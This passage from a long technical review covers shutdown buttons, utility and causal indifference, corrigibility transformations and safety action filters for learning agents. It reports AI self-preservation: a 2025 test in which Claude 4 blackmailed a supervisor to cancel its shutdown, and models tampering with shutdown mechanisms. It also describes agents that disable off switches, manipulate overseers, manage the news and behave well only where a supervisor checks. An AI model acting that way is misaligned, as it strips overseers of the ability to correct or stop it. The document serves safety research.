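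The designers could instead match the shutdown reward to what the agent would get by avoiding shutdown. But if the agent is exactly indifferent, its reward function no longer determines which action it takes. They could let the person break ties, but the agent would then defer wherever shutdown was available, which would defeat the purpose of giving it autonomy.

### What an override leaves open

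In Carey's games, hard-coding sets what happens after a shutdown order reaches the agent. The agent's earlier choices can still determine whether it reaches a place where the order works and whether anyone gives the order.

*Human Control* defines these conditions formally. An agent is obedient if

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

Here H = 0 is a request to shut down, S = 0 means that the agent and any subagents have shut down, and "do" means supposing that someone makes the request regardless of what came before. A person is vigilant if they request shutdown whenever stopping has a higher expected value, given what they know, than letting the agent continue.

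A chatbot trained to keep people talking might disobey a request to stop by opening a new chat window. An override that cuts the chatbot's power when the user asks it to stop would prevent this, provided no copy was running elsewhere. But the chatbot might also steer the conversation so that the user never asks, and then the override would not be triggered.

*Human Control* also defines a weaker form of obedience that covers only the requests people actually make. An agent can meet this condition by preventing every request. A perfect record of obeying shutdown orders is therefore weak evidence of control unless people were free to give such orders and well informed enough to do so.

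A person may also decide not to press the button because shutdown would do too much damage. An agent that runs an electricity network could make itself indispensable without deceiving anyone or interfering with the override. *Human Control* therefore adds a condition called caution, which requires that shutting the agent down has a non-negative expected value for the person. Obedience is easier to write into code than vigilance and caution, which both depend on what is good for that person, but someone still has to define what counts as a complete shutdown.

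Thorstad describes a 2025 test in which Claude 4, since replaced by newer models, tried to change a human's decision to shut it down. Researchers gave the model fictional emails indicating that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown. An override would not have helped if the supervisor had given in. However, a fictional scenario is weak evidence of how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

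An agent with a benevolent goal may still have an incentive to influence its overseers. *The Veto Variable* argues that an agent whose goal adds up everyone's welfare has a reason to keep people alive and well, but only a weak reason to avoid manipulating its overseers' judgement. If ten people in a population of a million hold the override, any harm to them from manipulation affects only one in 100,000 of the people whose welfare counts. The argument assumes that the agent considers its goal settled and sees no value in correction. An agent that expects oversight to catch its mistakes has a reason to preserve that oversight, even if there are few overseers.

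### One small verified module

Carey accepts that a shutdown button is useful only if some part of the system works, and wants that part to be small and simple enough for engineers to verify.

A check that relies on the agent's own model can fail when that model is wrong. Carey discusses a proposal in which an agent follows human orders for a while and tests whether its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, the agent defers to the person permanently. But suppose the model treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. When the person repeatedly chooses the good action, the agent's predictions look perfect, so it starts to act alone and always performs the bad one. If the good action was shutting down, the agent will ignore shutdown orders even though it passed the test.

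The module alone is not enough, so Carey also wants the agent to have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore it, and a small incentive to keep it. Both conditions should hold even if the designers have made large errors elsewhere. Engineers can verify the module's code, but the incentives come from the rest of the agent, where those errors may be.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes supplying these incentives directly, through a utility function with five separately weighted terms. In order of priority, the terms reward waiting for approval, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task.

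A two-term version shows how the weights work. Suppose the agent earns α for waiting and loses α for acting without approval, while the task is worth between −10 and 10. By acting without approval instead of waiting, the agent loses 2α and gains at most 20 from the task, so it waits whenever α is above 10. Weights of 11 and 100 both work, so the designers do not have to hit an exact value as they do with shutdown compensation. The agent also earns α for waiting whatever the person answers, which avoids Neth's problem with misleading signals.

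If the agent has to learn these terms, its estimates will contain errors. Nayebi proves that in a single step the probability of a safety failure is at most proportional to the error. But the proof requires a limit on the largest error across all possible situations, which a good average score on test data does not provide. The agent must also recognise that taking a detour counts as acting without approval, which the list of actions in the mathematical model already specifies.

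The guarantee for longer tasks is much narrower. It depends on γ, the value the agent places on a reward one step away relative to the same reward now. The theorem requires every safety margin to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is at least the sum of the four safety weights. The smallest margin is at most the fourth weight, and M is more than four times that weight, so the conditions as stated can hold only if γ is below 1/9. An agent that plans a long project would need a much higher γ.

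Nayebi also considers what happens if an attacker modifies the agent. No program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the safety conditions. For any computer program, one could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program eventually stops. A perfect safety checker could then tell whether any given program stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. This result does not rule out verifying one particular module, and Nayebi shows that checking is feasible over a limited number of steps. But it is a reason to keep the part that needs verification small and fixed.

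### Restraining an unwilling agent

Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build a system that "wants to resist its creators but cannot". In their analogy, engineers who realise that their toaster will burn the bread should fix the toaster rather than add a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Their objection applies even if a capable agent never finds a gap in its restraints. An agent with a reason to resist will spend some of its effort looking for a way to do so. They argue that it is already a mistake for programmers to write a search that would harm them if it succeeded, even if they expect it to fail.

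Carey answers that a shutdown button is for cases in which everything else has failed. Designers should try to build an agent that has no incentive to resist shutdown, but they may not succeed. If they fail, people will most need an override, and one that depends on the agent's cooperation will be at its least reliable.

The two positions overlap more than this exchange suggests, since Carey also wants an agent with no incentive to attack the module. They differ over what to do if removing that incentive fails. An override can still help then, but only if the agent cannot get around it.

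Supporters of an override must therefore assume that the agent will not find a worthwhile detour before someone stops it. Carey's hard-coded agent has the same faulty reward function and shutdown code whether or not a detour exists, but adding the detour as one more available action turns an expected value of 0.9 into a loss. Designers can list every action in a small game, but in the real world they may not know what the agent could do.

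Finding an unexpected option does not always take great intelligence. Soares and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The search had no understanding of radios or of what its designers intended, yet one of its solutions used tracks on the circuit board as a radio to pick up signals from nearby computers.

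Those who would rely on motivation instead assume that an agent can be capable enough to defeat its restraints while designers can still reliably shape its motives. Soares and colleagues offer this as a research goal rather than a method that engineers could use in place of an override.

An override is most useful for an agent that can do serious damage but cannot find a way around the button. It is hard to tell whether a particular agent still fits that description, because an agent that never avoids the button in testing may be unable to, or may have found a way and had no reason to use it yet.

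## Compensation formulas fed by learned estimates

Overriding an unwilling agent does not remove its reason to resist. Shutdown compensation should remove that reason, but the right amount of compensation changes with the agent's prospects, and training may not produce it. One proposal is for designers to write the compensation rule in code and use learned components only to supply the estimates that go into it.

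The correction formula of Soares and colleagues is such a rule. If someone presses the button after a first action a, the formula adds a correction to the shutdown utility U_S. The correction is the ordinary utility U_N that the agent expected without a press, minus the U_S that it expects with one.

### Wrong estimates that still cancel

Adding the correction to what the agent expects from U_S after a press gives

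E[U_S | pressed; a] + E[U_N | not pressed; a] − E[U_S | pressed; a] = E[U_N | not pressed; a]

This is also what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. The probability of a press therefore doesn't affect the agent's expected utility, and Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any U_N to change that probability.

The correction is calculated from the agent's own expectations, so it makes the agent indifferent to the button even when those expectations are wrong. In the earlier example, the agent expected 10 from carrying on and 2 from shutting down, so the correction was 8. Suppose the true values are 4 and 1, which call for a correction of only 3. The agent still expects 10 whether or not the button is pressed, so it has no preference. With the correction of 8, a press is actually worth 9 to the agent and no press only 4, but the agent chooses based on its own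 estimates.

The main attraction of the design is that code can ensure the agent uses the same learned estimate twice, even though nobody can guarantee that the estimate is accurate.

### Two estimates of the same future

An agent may calculate one value in two places. For example, a neural network might estimate the value of carrying on for the compensation rule, while a planner makes its own estimate when it compares actions. Suppose the planner's estimate is v(a), the rule uses v(a) + e, and p(a) is the probability of a press. The agent then values action a at

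(1 − p(a)) · v(a) + p(a) · (v(a) + e) = v(a) + p(a) · e

The last term gives the agent an incentive to influence whether the button is pressed. Suppose the default action is worth 10 and leaves a 50% chance of a press, and the agent can prevent or cause the press by giving up 0.02 of value.

| Action | Estimates agree | Rule's estimate 0.1 lower | Rule's estimate 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 10 | 9.95 | 10.05 |
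| Prevent the press | 9.98 | 9.98 | 9.98 |
| Cause the press | 9.98 | 9.88 | 10.08 |

A difference of 0.1 between the two calculations is enough to make the agent tamper with the button, although an error of 6 did no harm when both shared it. The agent tampers whenever the loss from doing so is smaller than the difference multiplied by the change in the probability of a press, which here is 0.05. If the difference varies from one action to another, the agent also tends to choose actions for which the rule overcompensates.

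Designers could add a margin to the correction so that any error favours shutdown. With a margin of 0.2 and errors of up to 0.1, the agent never gains by preventing a press, but it would accept a loss of up to 0.15 to raise the probability of a press from 50% to 100%. Thorstad drops the requirement that agents avoid causing shutdown requests, because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would lead to catastrophe, but that reason does not apply to an agent that seeks shutdown because the correction slightly overcompensates it.

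The formula also takes as input whether someone has pressed the button. If a trained network detects presses and misses 1% of them, the agent continues as before after those presses. Compensation does not help, because it makes the agent indifferent to the detector's reading, so the agent has no reason to repair the detector.

### Armstrong's method and its defects

Stuart Armstrong proposed the first version of utility indifference. According to Arbital, it added an offset equal to the highest utility the agent could expect under its normal utility function minus the highest it could expect under its shutdown function. The subtraction causes problems when the agent makes a series of choices. If the agent ignores later changes in the offset, it will disapprove of what its future self does. If it takes them into account, it loses no utility by taking an action that ruins shutdown, because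 the offset rises to match.

The formula of Soares and colleagues has the same weakness. They imagine an agent that writes software for the heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose it costs 0.01 to make the machines stop on command, and machines that ignore the command would cause a disaster after a press:

| Software | U_N without a press | U_S after a press | Correction | Total after a press |
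|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines stop | 9.99 | 2 | 7.99 | 9.99 |
| Machines ignore the command | 10 | −1,000 | 1,010 | 10 |

The agent chooses the second option to save 0.01. More generally, it will give up nothing to keep its shutdown button working or to build successors that obey shutdown commands. Soares and colleagues consider this hard to fix, because compensating the agent for utility lost through shutdown is central to the method.

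They also prove that, before any press, the agent behaves like a U_N maximiser that believes nobody will press the button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites a result by Armstrong that indifference and this kind of ignorance are in a sense equivalent. Acting on this false belief leads to what Soares and colleagues call managing the news. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails, so that watching the toss has an expected utility of 5. The agent could first build a small arm that presses the button on tails. Then, if the button isn't pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] rises to 10. The correction also gives the agent 10 after a press, so it expects 10 either way and builds the arm.

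An agent that cannot reach its own button might instead commit to doing something destructive if it has bad luck, so that the programmers press the button. None of this depends on learning errors, because the agent in the example knows the odds exactly.

Arbital discusses an alternative that gives the two utility functions fixed weights, such as 0.75 and 0.25, regardless of the real probability of a press. The compensation no longer has to balance, but the agent can still manage the news. If an asteroid will probably hit Earth, the agent can commit to pressing the button if and only if the asteroid hits. The futures without a press then contain no impact, and the agent values its plan as though the plan made an impact less likely.

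### Holtman's correction function

Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, calculates the correction from the state of the world at the moment of the press, instead of going back to the action before it:

correction(x) = V_N(x) − V_S(x)

Here V_N(x) is the value of state x to an agent that keeps its normal reward function, and V_S(x) is the value of x to an agent that follows the shutdown reward function. There is no "not pressed" condition for the agent to exploit.

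Holtman tested the rule in a simulated car factory. Each petrol car earned the agent a reward of 2 before a button was pressed and −2 afterwards, while each electric car earned 1 throughout. The agent could make ten cars per step, or make nine and lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without compensation, it lobbied for delay at every positive level of lobbying power. Raising the reward for electric cars after the press to exactly 2 stopped the lobbying, but the agent lobbied for a later press when that reward was 1.5 and an earlier one when it was 2.5. With the correction function, it did not lobby at any of the five levels shown.

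These simulations used no learned estimates, since the agent could predict its world perfectly, but they still show how a formula can fail when its two terms don't match. In one adaptation of the older formula, both terms counted the action just before the press. If that action produced nine petrol cars, the first term valued them at 18 and the second at −18, and the agent received the difference, an unearned 36. It lobbied for an earlier press to collect this bonus sooner.

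Another adaptation needed the expected value given no press, which is undefined when the agent is certain that a press is coming. The simulator used zero, and the agent lobbied for delay. A trained network would output some number here, with little or no data to support it.

The new rule also reduced news management. Holtman offered the agents a double-or-nothing bet in which an arm pressed the button if they lost. Agents with the older formulas took the bet even with a 30% chance of winning. Holtman's agent took it only if the odds were at least even, though it still ignored the fact that losing would trigger the button.

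Holtman proves that the agent follows its normal reward function before a press and its shutdown function afterwards. The first proof assumes that the agent's best action never alters its reward function, and that neither rewards nor physics depend on which reward function is in its core. Holtman says that the proof extends to agents with learned world models, provided those models are consistent enough to meet the conditions. The simulations show what else can go wrong:

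- The agent left the button alone if tampering cut that step's production by 1%, but pressed or disabled it if tampering raised production by 1%.
- The agent would not give up one car to protect equipment that it needed only after a press. Holtman fixed this with a large penalty that applies whenever the value achievable after a press falls below a minimum.
- The agent agreed to delete its correction function in return for six extra petrol cars, though not for four. A penalty of 10,000 for changing the reward function raised the price to about 5,000 cars.

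The last result matters for any rule written in code, because an agent may be able to change the rule even when training cannot. Holtman also suggests avoiding a learned button detector by having a control centre regularly send cryptographically signed permission to continue. Fixed code then treats a missing signal as a button press.

A subtler failure involves the world model. To calculate V_S, the agent imagines a version of itself whose core contains only the shutdown reward function. After a real press, the agent behaves exactly as this imagined version would, but its core contains the full reward function. The agent can therefore build a device that reads its core and sabotages production only if it finds the shutdown function alone. This lowers V_S and raises the correction, while the real factory keeps running. In the simulation, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an earlier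 press.

Shielding the core could make such a device useless, so that the agent loses more than it gains by building it. But Holtman points out that an agent with a flawed model of physics might believe the device would work, expect the higher compensation, and build it anyway. Holtman's second correction function calculates both terms with the same reward function in the core, so there is no difference to detect. The proof for this version assumes only that the agent keeps its reward function intact.

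### Causal indifference

Another way to avoid balancing two values is to make the agent plan for both instructions, as if its own actions could not affect which one it gets. Jessica Taylor and Chris Olah proposed this idea, now called causal indifference. In the version given in *Human Control*, by Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt, the agent maximises

E[R_N | do(no request)] + E[R_S | do(request)]

R_N and R_S are the normal and shutdown rewards. As before, "do" means setting the instruction directly, which differs from learning that nobody requested shutdown. In the coin example, building the arm no longer helps, because setting the button to "not pressed" gives the agent no information about the coin. Building the arm and watching are both worth 5.

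Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. In the machinery example, software that obeys commands scores 9.99 + 2 = 11.99, while the alternative scores 10 − 1,000 = −990. Adding a constant to R_S raises every action's score equally, so the shutdown reward does not have to be exact, and the penalty for ignoring a request only has to be large enough.

The formula is fixed, but a learned world model has to predict what would happen under each imagined instruction. Suppose a network learns from records of earlier runs, and the coin landed heads in every run with an arm and no press. If the network learns only this correlation, it will predict 10 for the arm. The agent then manages the news again, even though the formula is unchanged. Arbital raises a separate concern that an agent ignoring real correlations with the button might assign very low probability to the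 world it is in.

*Human Control* proves guarantees for both kinds of indifference using the conditions discussed earlier: obedience, vigilance and caution. An agent that meets all three has non-negative expected value for the person. The proof for utility indifference assumes that pursuing the normal goal leaves the person vigilant and the agent able to obey, that both instructions always have nonzero probability, and that shutdown never has negative expected value. The guarantee covers only requests that people actually make. Causal indifference also guarantees obedience to hypothetical requests, and this requires only that some obedient policy exists. Its proof still assumes that the agent's best policy is cautious and keeps the person vigilant.

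A counterexample shows why that assumption matters. An agent earns a little extra reward by manipulating a person, who may then fail to request shutdown when it is needed. Both kinds of agent manipulate the person, because the reward does not depend on changing the instruction. The person's expected utility is −1/4, which is worse than shutting the agent down. The two researchers also propose making the three conditions explicit constraints, which guarantees that the agent meets all three if any policy can. However, the agent would need the person's true utility function to check vigilance and caution, and designers who had that function could tell the agent to maximise it instead.

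### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lets the agent refuse shutdown but rewards it for accepting. With each action, the agent also chooses whether to accept or reject any update to its goal, including shutdown. Its reward for the action is the predicted long-term value under the original goal if the agent were to reject updates, plus a small bonus δ if it actually accepts them. The agent maximises only this immediate reward.

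Suppose the task is worth 10, unplugging the off switch costs 1, and accepting a requested update would leave the original goal with only 4. With a bonus of 0.5, the values are:

| Action | Updates | Original goal | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Reject | 10 | 10 |
| Work | Accept | 4 | 10.5 |
| Unplug the switch and work | Reject | 9 | 9 |
| Unplug the switch and work | Accept | 9 | 9.5 |

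Because the agent loses nothing by rejecting the update, it has no reason to accept a loss to unplug the switch, and the bonus makes it accept the update. Any positive bonus works in principle, so the designers do not have to set it to an exact value.

Code fixes the rule and the bonus, and a network can learn the value estimate. Hudson notes that using the same estimate for accepting and rejecting preserves the incentive to accept, however inaccurate the estimate is. But the choice between working normally and unplugging the switch relies on two different estimates, so it lacks this protection. If the network overvalues unplugging by 1.2, accepting updates after unplugging scores 10.7, and the agent disables the switch. The agent's estimates must therefore be accurate enough to show that unplugging is a waste. Hudson also warns that designers need to ensure that interfering with the signal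 has a downside for the agent, because the transformation does not discourage interference that has none.

Hudson proves that an agent with the transformed goal has no incentive to avoid proper updates and performs as well as one with the original goal until someone requests such an update. The original goal must not include its own preservation as an end in itself, and the performance result assumes that the world responds to the agent's actions the same way whatever goal the agent has. An extension covers agents that the first agent creates, but it assumes that designers can list the actions that would create an agent without these properties.

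In a small grid world, Hudson trained 64 networks with each of five reward schemes. To reach a goal, an agent had to cross a tile that triggered a proper shutdown request 90% of the time, unless the agent first pressed a button to disable the tile. The agent was supposed to disable a second tile, which triggered improper requests. With both tiles active, 57 of the 64 networks trained with the transformation accepted a proper shutdown, and none rejected one. With only the proper tile active, 59 accepted. Under the other schemes, acceptance stayed below 10%.

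Even with the transformation, two networks disabled the proper tile when both were active. Among the 64 networks that had no option to reject shutdown, 40 learned to disable the proper tile in one of the same two environments and 51 did in the other. In a second experiment, picking certain fruit triggered a change of goal, and agents that could not reject the change learned to avoid that fruit. In both experiments, forcing agents to accept a request encouraged them to prevent it.

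Once an agent always accepts updates, it stops generating examples of what follows a rejection, and the learned estimate depends on those examples. Hudson suggests making the agent reject some updates during training to keep the estimate accurate.

### Training a policy on a compensated reward

The cancellation proofs describe an agent that uses the formula when it chooses an action. For many trained agents, the formula only determines the rewards during training, and the finished policy turns observations into actions without calculating it. Exact compensation in the reward therefore does not ensure that the policy is indifferent.

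Suppose a policy tampers with the button with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where training adjusts z. The slope of the expected reward with respect to z is

p(1 − p) · (reward for tampering − reward for leaving the button alone)

If compensation is exact and tampering carries no penalty, the slope is zero. A policy that starts by tampering half the time keeps doing so, apart from random drift. If tampering carries a penalty of 0.1, training with a step size of 1 reduces the probability of tampering, p, from 50% to 1% in about 1,080 steps and to 0.1% in about 10,100. It keeps falling but never reaches zero. Compensation thus removes the pressure to tamper with the button but does not train the policy to avoid tampering.

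A strict preference gives training a stronger signal. If leaving the button alone earned 0.5 more than tampering, p would reach 1% in about 220 steps. Hudson similarly argues that because the acceptance bonus reinforces accepting updates with every action, training should encourage that behaviour even if the network does not really pursue a goal. The experiments support this in small grid worlds, but Hudson has not tested the method on large language models.

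The learning rules that Orseau and Armstrong studied offer only limited reassurance. According to Arbital, a Q-learning agent is indifferent to interruption because it cannot represent one. A more capable agent would probably understand that shutdown stops it from finishing its task.

Training may also give a policy a tendency to finish tasks even when shutdown would earn the same reward. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites evidence that some models tamper with a shutdown mechanism to complete unfinished work. That evidence does not show how models trained on compensated rewards would behave. The method in *ShutdownMod* could help test this by replaying recorded agent tasks and inserting shutdown requests at different points. Using new recordings also makes it less likely that the test was in a model's training data.

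## Action filters and how training adapts to them

Designers can check each action before it takes effect instead of trying to make a policy safe through its reward. Engineers who use reinforcement learning in robotics already do this with action filters. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) reserves the term "provably safe" for methods that guarantee safety during both training and use. The guarantee comes from the filter, so it holds whatever the policy has learned. Whether the policy learns to avoid triggering the filter depends largely on the training algorithm.

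### Checking each action

The filter needs a rule that marks every combination of state and action as verified safe or not. The rule has to account for more than the next step. Suppose a robot is 8 metres from a wall and moving at 3 metres per step. At each step it can change its speed by up to 1 metre per step in either direction, then moves at the new speed. If it speeds up to 4, it ends the step 4 metres from the wall without hitting anything. But even with full braking, it would travel 3 metres in the next step and 2 in the one after, so it would crash.

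The rule therefore approves an action only if the next state is safe and offers at least one approved action of its own. If the robot speeds up to u, somewhere between 3 and 4, it has 8 − u metres left. Full braking then takes

(u − 1) + (u − 2) + (u − 3) = 3u − 6

metres. The robot can stop in time if 3u − 6 is no more than 8 − u, which means that u can be at most 3.5. The safe speed changes run from −1 to +0.5.

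The guarantee follows by induction. If the system starts in a state with an approved action, that action leads to another state with an approved action, and so on until the task ends. The rule may reject some safe actions, but it must never approve an unsafe one.

Krasowski and colleagues divide filters by what they do about unsafe actions. Suppose the policy would like to raise the robot's speed by 0.9:

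| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Replacement | The filter substitutes a safe action, such as full braking or a random safe speed change |
| Projection | The filter substitutes the nearest safe action, +0.5 |
| Masking | The policy can choose only from −1 to +0.5, so it never proposes +0.9 |

Masking is simplest when the agent has a short list of actions. The code sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the other probabilities until they add to one.

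Projection changes the policy's proposed action the least, but it can leave the agent with few safe actions afterwards. After the filter allows +0.5, the robot is 4.5 metres from the wall at a speed of 3.5, and full braking is its only safe action. Krasowski and colleagues saw the set of safe actions shrink like this in their experiments. They also found that small numerical errors could leave the projection without a solution, so the filter needs a fallback, such as a braking routine verified in advance.

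### What the guarantee assumes

The filter uses a model to predict the results of an action, and the model has to cover everything the real system might do. If the floor is wet and full braking reduces the robot's speed by only 0.8, the approved speed of 3.5 leads to a crash two steps later. Designers usually allow for such differences by assuming that disturbances stay within a stated limit and checking the worst case. The filter also needs an estimate of the current state with a known margin of error, so engineers have to verify the sensors and the software that interprets their readings.

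The rule must cover the harm that people care about. A rule against hitting a wall does not protect a person standing in front of it. Designers often settle for a narrower rule, such as one that ignores collisions caused by others. A rule can also be so cautious that the agent achieves nothing, such as one that keeps a car at the side of the road.

These requirements limit where engineers can use such filters. One way of computing the safe states becomes infeasible for systems with more than four state variables, and faster methods cannot represent every shape of safe region. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still lists the ability to evaluate an action's safety in a given state as an important assumption.

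A temporary override can also create risk after it ends. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose policies keep a memory of what they have observed. During an override, the memory keeps updating, but on manoeuvres the policy did not choose. The risk of collision rose after the policy regained control. The changed memory led to different actions, which took the drone on a different path and changed its memory further. The best of three redesigned networks reduced these collisions by 74% without making uninterrupted flights worse.

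### Results with and without filters

In a 2022 survey, Krasowski and colleagues screened 620 papers and found 47 that met their definition of provably safe. They then compared the three kinds of filter on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and holding a drone steady in a vertical plane. They used five training algorithms, two of which were versions of the same algorithm, and repeated each run with ten random seeds.

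No filtered agent broke the safety rule. The unfiltered agents broke it during training and kept breaking it after their performance had levelled off. In the drone task, agents using replacement earned more reward on average than those using projection or masking, and relied less on the filter. These were small control problems with well-understood physics, so the ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

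The researchers also varied what the training algorithm recorded after the filter changed an action. If the robot proposes +0.9 and the filter executes +0.5, the algorithm can learn from the proposed action, the executed action, or the proposed action with a penalty for triggering the filter. Agents trained with the penalty earned the highest reward and needed the fewest interventions, and on average they outperformed the unfiltered agents. Learning from the executed action helped when the filter used projection but hurt when it used replacement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) nevertheless recommends training the critic, which estimates how good actions are, on the executed action.

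*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why a penalty is useful. Under projection, proposals of +0.6 and +1 both become +0.5 and receive the same reward, so the policy cannot learn from the reward which proposal is closer to being safe. *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this can remove the gradient and leave training stuck indefinitely. A penalty equal to the squared distance from the nearest safe action subtracts 0.01 for the first proposal and 0.25 for the second, which restores a gradient towards the safe range.

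Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of training with a projection filter. In the first, the algorithm treats the filter as part of the environment. In the second, the filter is the last layer of the policy, and the algorithm computes gradients through it. They tested both on four tasks, with seven training runs for each set-up. For policies that always choose the same action in a given state, the first method usually did better without further adjustments, and some runs of the second never converged. With suitable penalties, the second method matched or beat the first but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

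A policy that trains behind a filter without a penalty for blocked proposals may keep proposing unsafe actions, because the filter removes their consequences. Engineers who later switch the filter off would be left with an unsafe policy. A penalty makes this outcome less likely, but it favours any proposal the filter allows, including harmful ones that the filter's rule misses.

### When adaptation matters

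If the assumptions hold, no policy can break the guarantee, because the proof covers every sequence of approved actions. A policy that adapts to the filter is dangerous only where the rule allows harmful actions. Suppose an agent has 1,000 ways of causing some harm and the filter blocks 990 of them. An agent that picks among them at random gets through 1% of the time. If training rewards the harmful result, the agent can learn to pick only the ten unblocked ways, and then every attempt gets through.

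In an experiment by William Saunders and colleagues, an agent learned to produce adversarial examples, inputs that a learned filter misjudged (cited in Langlois and Everitt, 2021, *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*).

Langlois and Everitt set out to predict which training algorithms would adapt. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards and the probabilities of moving between states. They added a function

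P_A(a | π, s)

which gives the probability that action a takes place in state s when the agent's policy is π. They call the result a modified-action Markov decision process. Without a filter, P_A is simply the probability that the policy gives to a. The function takes the whole policy as an input, so it can also describe a supervisor who tests how the agent would act elsewhere, or who inspects the activity inside its network, before letting it proceed.

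An agent can avoid such modifications in two ways. It can steer towards states where the filter constrains it less, for instance by hiding from its supervisor or disabling an off switch. The networks in Hudson's grid world did this when they disabled a tile to avoid receiving a shutdown request. Langlois and Everitt call a tendency to behave this way an adversarial state incentive. An agent can also change its policy so that it does not trigger the filter in the current state, for instance by making the policy look harmless to an inspector. A tendency to do this is an adversarial policy incentive.

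### Why Q-learning ignores a filter

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor that leads to a doorway. Going through the doorway earns a reward of 10, and stopping there earns 0. A filter at the doorway replaces "go" with "stop" half the time. The agent can walk straight to the doorway, or it can disable the filter first, which subtracts 1 from its reward.

Q-learning keeps a table of values Q(s, a), one for each action in each state. After an action earns reward r and leads to state s′, the algorithm moves the entry for that action towards

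r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where the maximum is over all actions a′ in the new state, and γ is the weight on future reward. With γ set to 1 for simplicity, learning goes as follows:

1. When "go" takes place at the doorway, its entry moves towards 10.
2. When the filter substitutes "stop", the algorithm updates the entry for "stop", which moves towards 0. The entry for "go" stays the same.
3. In the corridor, the algorithm values walking by the best entry at the doorway, which is 10.
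4. Disabling the filter first is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent walks.

The calculation does not use the filter's 50% chance of intervening. Langlois and Everitt prove that, in general, Q-learning converges to the values that would be correct without a filter, provided every action is carried out infinitely often in every state.

An algorithm that directly maximises reward compares whole policies by what they actually earn. Evolution strategies, for example, try many variations of a policy and move towards those that earn the most. Walking straight to the doorway earns 5 on average and disabling the filter earns 9, so such an algorithm learns to disable the filter.

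Sarsa estimates the value of the next state from one particular action there instead of the best one. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. Virtual Sarsa draws that action from the agent's own policy, which comes to favour "go", so walking is worth 10 and the agent does not disable the filter. Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so walking is worth only 5 and the agent disables the filter.

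At the doorway, however, Empirical Sarsa still compares 10 for "go" with 0 for "stop". It accounts for later filters but ignores the one acting on its current choice. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) distinguishes the algorithms by which causal effects of the filter they take into account. Empirical Sarsa therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. In some environments it has no stable solution to converge to.

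Q-learning ignores the filter only if the algorithm records the executed action, as in step 2. If it recorded "go" even when the filter had substituted "stop", the entry for "go" would settle at 5, and Q-learning would learn to disable the filter too. In the benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, the best results came from recording the proposed action and adding a penalty. This improves performance with the filter in place, but it also creates an incentive for Q-learning to remove the filter.

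### The oversight, off-switch and whisky experiments

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions on four algorithms. In their oversight task, the agent chooses to do a job in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it gets the opposite. Completing the job earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality. The agent can also exploit a flaw in the reward function, which earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which earns −3.

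All 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. The last column gives the average reward that follows from the rules of the task:

| Algorithm | Choice | In simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit | 0.6 |
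| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |

An agent that chose reality and always completed the job honestly would average 1.8, but no algorithm learned to do this. Evolution strategies produced a policy that behaved well only where the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa are arguably preferable despite their low rewards, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward function is faulty. The supervisor still has to repair the reward function before the agent is useful.

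In the off-switch task, an agent on a small grid must cross a square to reach its goal, and an off switch there has a 50% chance of stopping it permanently. The agent can disable the switch by first making a detour to press a button. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned not to press the button, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to press it. The plotted results cover 15 runs of each algorithm, although an appendix mentions 10. Some Virtual Sarsa runs alternated between the two strategies during training, probably because the learning rate was fixed.

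A third task shows how ignoring interventions can hurt an agent's performance. The agent can cross a square containing a bottle of whisky on its way to a goal. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards 90% of the agent's actions are random. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to go around it.

The whisky and the off switch both replace the agent's chosen actions with others, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. A robot trained to ignore overrides might also ignore the risk of damaging its own motors. Designers can separate the two cases by recording executed actions for overrides and proposed actions for damage, but they have to know in advance which replacements are overrides and which are damage. This method also works only if the replacement depends on what the policy would do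 in the current state, so it would not work for the supervisor in the oversight task.

### Safe interruptibility

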